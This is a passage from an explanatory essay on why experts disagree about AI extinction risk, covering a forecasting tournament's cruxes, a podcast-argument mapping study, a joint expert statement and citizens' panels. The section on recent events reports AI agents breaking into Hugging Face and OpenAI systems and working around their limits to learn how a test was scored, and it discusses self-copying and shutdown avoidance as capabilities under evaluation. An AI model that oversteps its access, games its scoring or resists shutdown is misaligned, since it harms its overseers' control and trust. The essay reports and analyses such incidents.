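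The Forecasting Research Institute reports that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the result. Both groups also expected AI to become very capable. The sceptics' median probability that AI would surpass people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100 was 90%, and the worried group's was 88%. They disagreed about how soon AI would far exceed people at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

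The two groups also reasoned differently. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after people arrived. The worried participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought a poor guide to the future.

### What a crux is worth

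The participants' main task was to find cruxes that would be settled by 2030. To compare candidates, the organisers needed to measure how much the answer to a question would tell someone. Suppose a person thinks catastrophe has probability p. They expect the answer to be yes with probability q, and their estimate would become p₁ after a yes and p₀ after a no. To be consistent, they must have

p = q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₀.

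If H(p) is the entropy of the estimate, here a measure of how uncertain the person is about catastrophe, then the answer should reduce their uncertainty on average by

H(p) − [q × H(p₁) + (1 − q) × H(p₀)].

An oracle who revealed whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all the uncertainty, H(p), so dividing a question's value by H(p) gives that value as a share of the most anyone could learn. In the Institute's example, a worried person puts the risk at 25% and the chance of a yes to their question at 20%. A yes would lower their risk estimate to 6.2% and a no would raise it to 29.7%. By the entropy formula, the question is about 5% as informative as the oracle. A sceptic who starts at 1%, and would move to 3.37% after a yes to a different question and 0.41% after a no, has a question about 9% as informative. These results fit the Institute's description of both questions as 5–10%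 as informative as the oracle. At least half the participants in each group had a question that informative.

Some alarming events are useless as cruxes. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute, someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 3% and would keep it there even after a cyber-attack that killed or injured at least a hundred people. The attack would matter a great deal, but it would give this person no new information about the larger risk.

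A question can be informative for two people without bringing their estimates closer together. If they agree on how likely a yes is, and the more worried person would remain so after either answer, the expected gap between them equals their current gap, because the consistency rule requires each person's possible future estimates to average out to their present one. A crux can be expected to narrow the gap only if the two people disagree about how likely a yes is, or if some answer would make the less worried person the more worried one.

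In an invented example, a worried person at 25% thinks there is a 60% chance that evaluators will find a certain dangerous ability in an AI system by 2030. Their estimate would become 30% if so and 17.5% if not. A sceptic at 1% puts the chance of the discovery at only 20%, and would go to 3% or 0.5%. The gap between them is now 24 points. It would be 27 points after the discovery and 17 without it. If we give the discovery a 40% chance, midway between their two opinions, the expected gap is

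0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 17 = 21 points.

The discovery would triple the sceptic's estimate but still leave the two estimates further apart in percentage points. In this example, they would move closer only if evaluators found nothing.

The best real crux narrowed disagreement less than this. It was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of participants, learning the answer was expected to reduce a gap of 22.7 points to 21.48, or by about 5%. A demonstration of these capabilities would impress sceptics who distrusted the theory, while years of progress without one would somewhat reassure the worried group.

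Other cruxes mostly mattered to one side. The worried group wanted to know how alignment research would turn out, while the sceptics wanted to know about new lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Evidence that settled one group's doubts might therefore not change the other group's views. AI's near-term effect on the economy, which is often debated in public, was not a strong crux for either group. One very informative question for both was whether their own peers would change their minds. This could be deference, but the Institute thinks it more likely that people would see a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign of surprising new evidence.

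The Institute doubts that any single question could settle a disagreement this large, because the two groups would probably disagree less already if such a question existed. It has invited readers to propose better questions.

### Near agreement over a thousand years

The groups' estimates were much closer when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in people's well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. The worried group's median was 40%, and the sceptics' was 30%. The sceptics spread their probability over the whole period, while the worried group concentrated theirs before 2100. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humanity as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

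This is weaker than an agreement about extinction, because the organisers changed both the period and the outcomes, and the groups may have had different disasters in mind. It does show that "sceptic" can be misleading, because several of the sceptics thought their own estimates worryingly high. One said that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy as a 25% chance. But someone who expects the transition in 2450 can hope that institutions will first learn from centuries of smaller accidents, so they could disagree about a pause with someone who expects it in 2045, even if both want safety research.

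Adversarial collaborations rarely convert participants in other fields either. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. The scholars surveyed could usually run a new experiment together, but the participants in the AI study had no comparable experiment to run, so they had to argue about what future evidence would mean.

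### Which cruxes have events touched?

Most of the study's questions will be settled in 2030, but the July attack on Hugging Face is already relevant to some of them. Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, reports that the agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, and that OpenAI noticed only when Hugging Face told it. METR, the group named in the best crux, investigated. The reading list for Shapira, in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, includes testimony on such incidents that METR's Chris Painter gave to the US Senate on 30 September.

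This comes close to the demonstration that the sceptics said would move them, but does not clearly qualify. The agents worked around their limits, which is different from copying themselves or avoiding shutdown. People can also reasonably disagree about whether breaking in to learn how a test is scored counts as seeking power. The crux's criteria were already unclear to one reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary in 2024. The reader could not tell whether they required an AI to start new copies when one is switched off or to infiltrate secure computing clusters, which is much harder.

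The incident is also mixed evidence about how well society will respond. OpenAI's failure to notice the attack should make people more worried. But politicians have since paid more attention to AI risk, and a similar rise in attention led some worried participants to lower their estimates in 2023. AI's rapid progress in mathematics and programming matters less here than its news coverage might suggest, because progress in many capabilities was a weak crux for both groups.

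New estimates from the original 22 people would be useful. Without those estimates, the best available evidence is how other sceptics have reacted, and their reactions differ. Pinker now counts poorly constrained agents among the serious dangers. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, discussed the Hugging Face attack with Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* and still put extinction by AI in the same category as an alien landing.

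### Mapping arguments from a distance

An adversarial collaboration takes weeks of experts' time. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the sources of disagreement without asking anyone to take part. They used the first 493 episodes (April 2018 to March 2026) of Lex Fridman's podcast, which features very long interviews with scientists and technology executives. Language models extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI and the premises behind each one, then sorted the premises into five types: present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. Two models did each task independently, and a third compared their work with the source and made the final decision.

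The models then paired every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one, except when both came from the same speaker. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs. For each contradiction, the models looked for the premises that clashed and separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root disagreement were settled.

One pair consists of LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist. LeCun expects AI assistants to block manipulation by hostile AI systems, much as spam filters block unwanted email. Yampolskiy thinks keeping a superintelligence safe for ever would be like writing the most complex program in history without a single mistake. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious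 failure.

On existential risk, speakers clashed about some types of premise much more often than others, relative to how common each type was. The types' shares of the root disagreements were very different from their shares of the premises.

| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
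| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Two-thirds of the root disagreements concerned what will happen or what causes what. Disputes about jobs looked similar, and forecasts alone made up nearly half of their root disagreements. Disputes about AI companions seemed to depend more on values and on what counts as a real relationship, but there were too few arguments to be sure. The optimist and the pessimist contradicted each other in only about a quarter of the pairs.

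Koçak and colleagues give two replies to the objection that people often leave their values unstated. They say that their method recovers unstated premises, including 42.5% of the premises about values, and that the adversarial collaboration also found little conflict over values. The second reply is weaker than it looks, because the collaboration mostly asked people for forecasts. Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, so differences in values have little effect on arguments about how likely it is. Values matter more to what a society should do about the risk, for example whether to delay new medicines to make extinction less likely. The table therefore doesn't show that better forecasts would settle AI policy.

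The study has other limits. One host chose all the guests, and his taste for technical subjects probably favours arguments about mechanisms. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but it is harder to judge whether two arguments clash over a cause or a forecast. Speakers could not correct the models or withdraw a careless remark.

Koçak and colleagues also found that pessimistic conclusions rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones, 5.85 on average compared with 5.47. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration distrusted long arguments, but this difference is too small to justify trusting the pessimistic arguments much less. If each premise independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be 56% for the average optimistic argument and 54% for the average pessimistic one.

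The map is most useful to people who have not taken a side. A legislator can use it to see that LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about whether mistakes will be recoverable, which their p(doom) estimates alone would not reveal. It does not help the speakers agree with each other.

### What opponents can sign together

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, and contributors to *AI 2027* published a joint list of points of agreement in the magazine *Asterisk*. Even the names of their theories had seemed to contradict each other. They resolved much of the contradiction by agreeing that AI would be a normal technology until someone built strong artificial general intelligence, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived in the near future. Their remaining dispute was mostly about when it would arrive and how quickly its effects would spread.

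They also agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet, that nobody had solved the alignment problem, and that AI systems should not control critical infrastructure. They supported transparency, audits, and more expertise in government. All of them thought it would be bad if a company secretly used AI to improve its own AI very rapidly, and wanted governments to watch for this.

The text does not show that anyone changed their mind, since the authors may have believed all of this before they met. They had also chosen to cooperate, and people such as Yudkowsky, Andreessen and Gebru were not among them. The list is useful to legislators who hear that experts disagree about AI, because it shows which measures do not have to wait for the disagreement to end. But some of its wording is loose enough to hide further disputes. For example, two people who support audits may want very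 different powers for the auditor.

A shorter statement can attract more support but reveal less about what its supporters want. At the Harvard event, Kestin and Soares also asked about the May 2023 statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the audience agreed with it, although 43% put the chance of catastrophe below 40%. In a July 2023 poll, 70% of American voters also agreed. People can sign the statement whether they want a worldwide ban or a larger research budget.

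### When ordinary citizens decide

Members of the public can take part in disputes among experts. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms. Scientists, including Harvard's own biologists, were divided. Some feared that altered bacteria might escape and cause disease, and others thought the danger slight. The mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, Alfred Vellucci, openly opposed the plan. After crowded public hearings, the city council asked for a pause in the riskier experiments and appointed a review board of local residents.

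The board had eight members, including a nurse who was also a nun, and none did this kind of research. They met for several months, spent more than a hundred hours on the work, and heard scientists from both sides, at one point in a session run like a trial. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the federal government's safety rules and some stricter local ones. The council made these recommendations law in February. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

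The Cambridge review is an encouraging case. A frightened city allowed the research under stricter rules, without leaving the decision to the people who wanted to do it. The review's members started out ignorant of the subject, but they had time to question witnesses and no earlier public statements to defend. The feared epidemic never came, but as with the Y2K repairs, that cannot show whether the stricter rules were needed.

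The board's task was easier than a similar one for AI would be. It had to answer a narrow question about particular laboratories in one city. The experiments stopped while it worked, so a slow debate did no harm. The council could also enforce the answer, whereas Cambridge could not enforce a decision about a model that a company trains in another state and offers worldwide.

Citizens' panels on AI have usually considered narrower questions than extinction. In 2019 two British citizens' juries, each with 18 members, spent five days considering whether an AI system should be more accurate or better able to explain its decisions. The jurors preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but thought explanations at least as important for hiring and criminal justice. Experts cannot settle that choice with better forecasts, because it depends on what people want from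 a hospital or a court. In 2024 a Belgian panel of 60 randomly chosen citizens made nonbinding recommendations on the European Union's AI policy.

A panel could polarise, as the like-minded groups in Colorado did. Deliberative polls, which survey people before and after organised discussion, reduce this risk by bringing together a cross-section of the public and giving everyone balanced information. *DeliberationBench* (2026) cites earlier research in which these polls reduced polarisation. In its own experiment, 4,088 Americans discussed policy questions with language models, and their opinions shifted in much the same way as those of people in deliberative polls. Using language models could make deliberation much cheaper, but on questions about AI it would also let AI companies' products shape public opinion about those companies.

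*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, another experiment from 2026, suggests how hard that influence would be to judge. Participants moved on average against facial recognition, and their opinions changed by about the same amount in total whether or not an AI system had guided their reflection. The guidance changed when opinions shifted, but the researchers could not tell whether a shift during the guided stage came from careful thought or from steering by the AI. An organiser who wanted to use such a system could publish its instructions and run some groups without it. Cambridge's board had a simpler safeguard, since its members could question both sides' witnesses in person.
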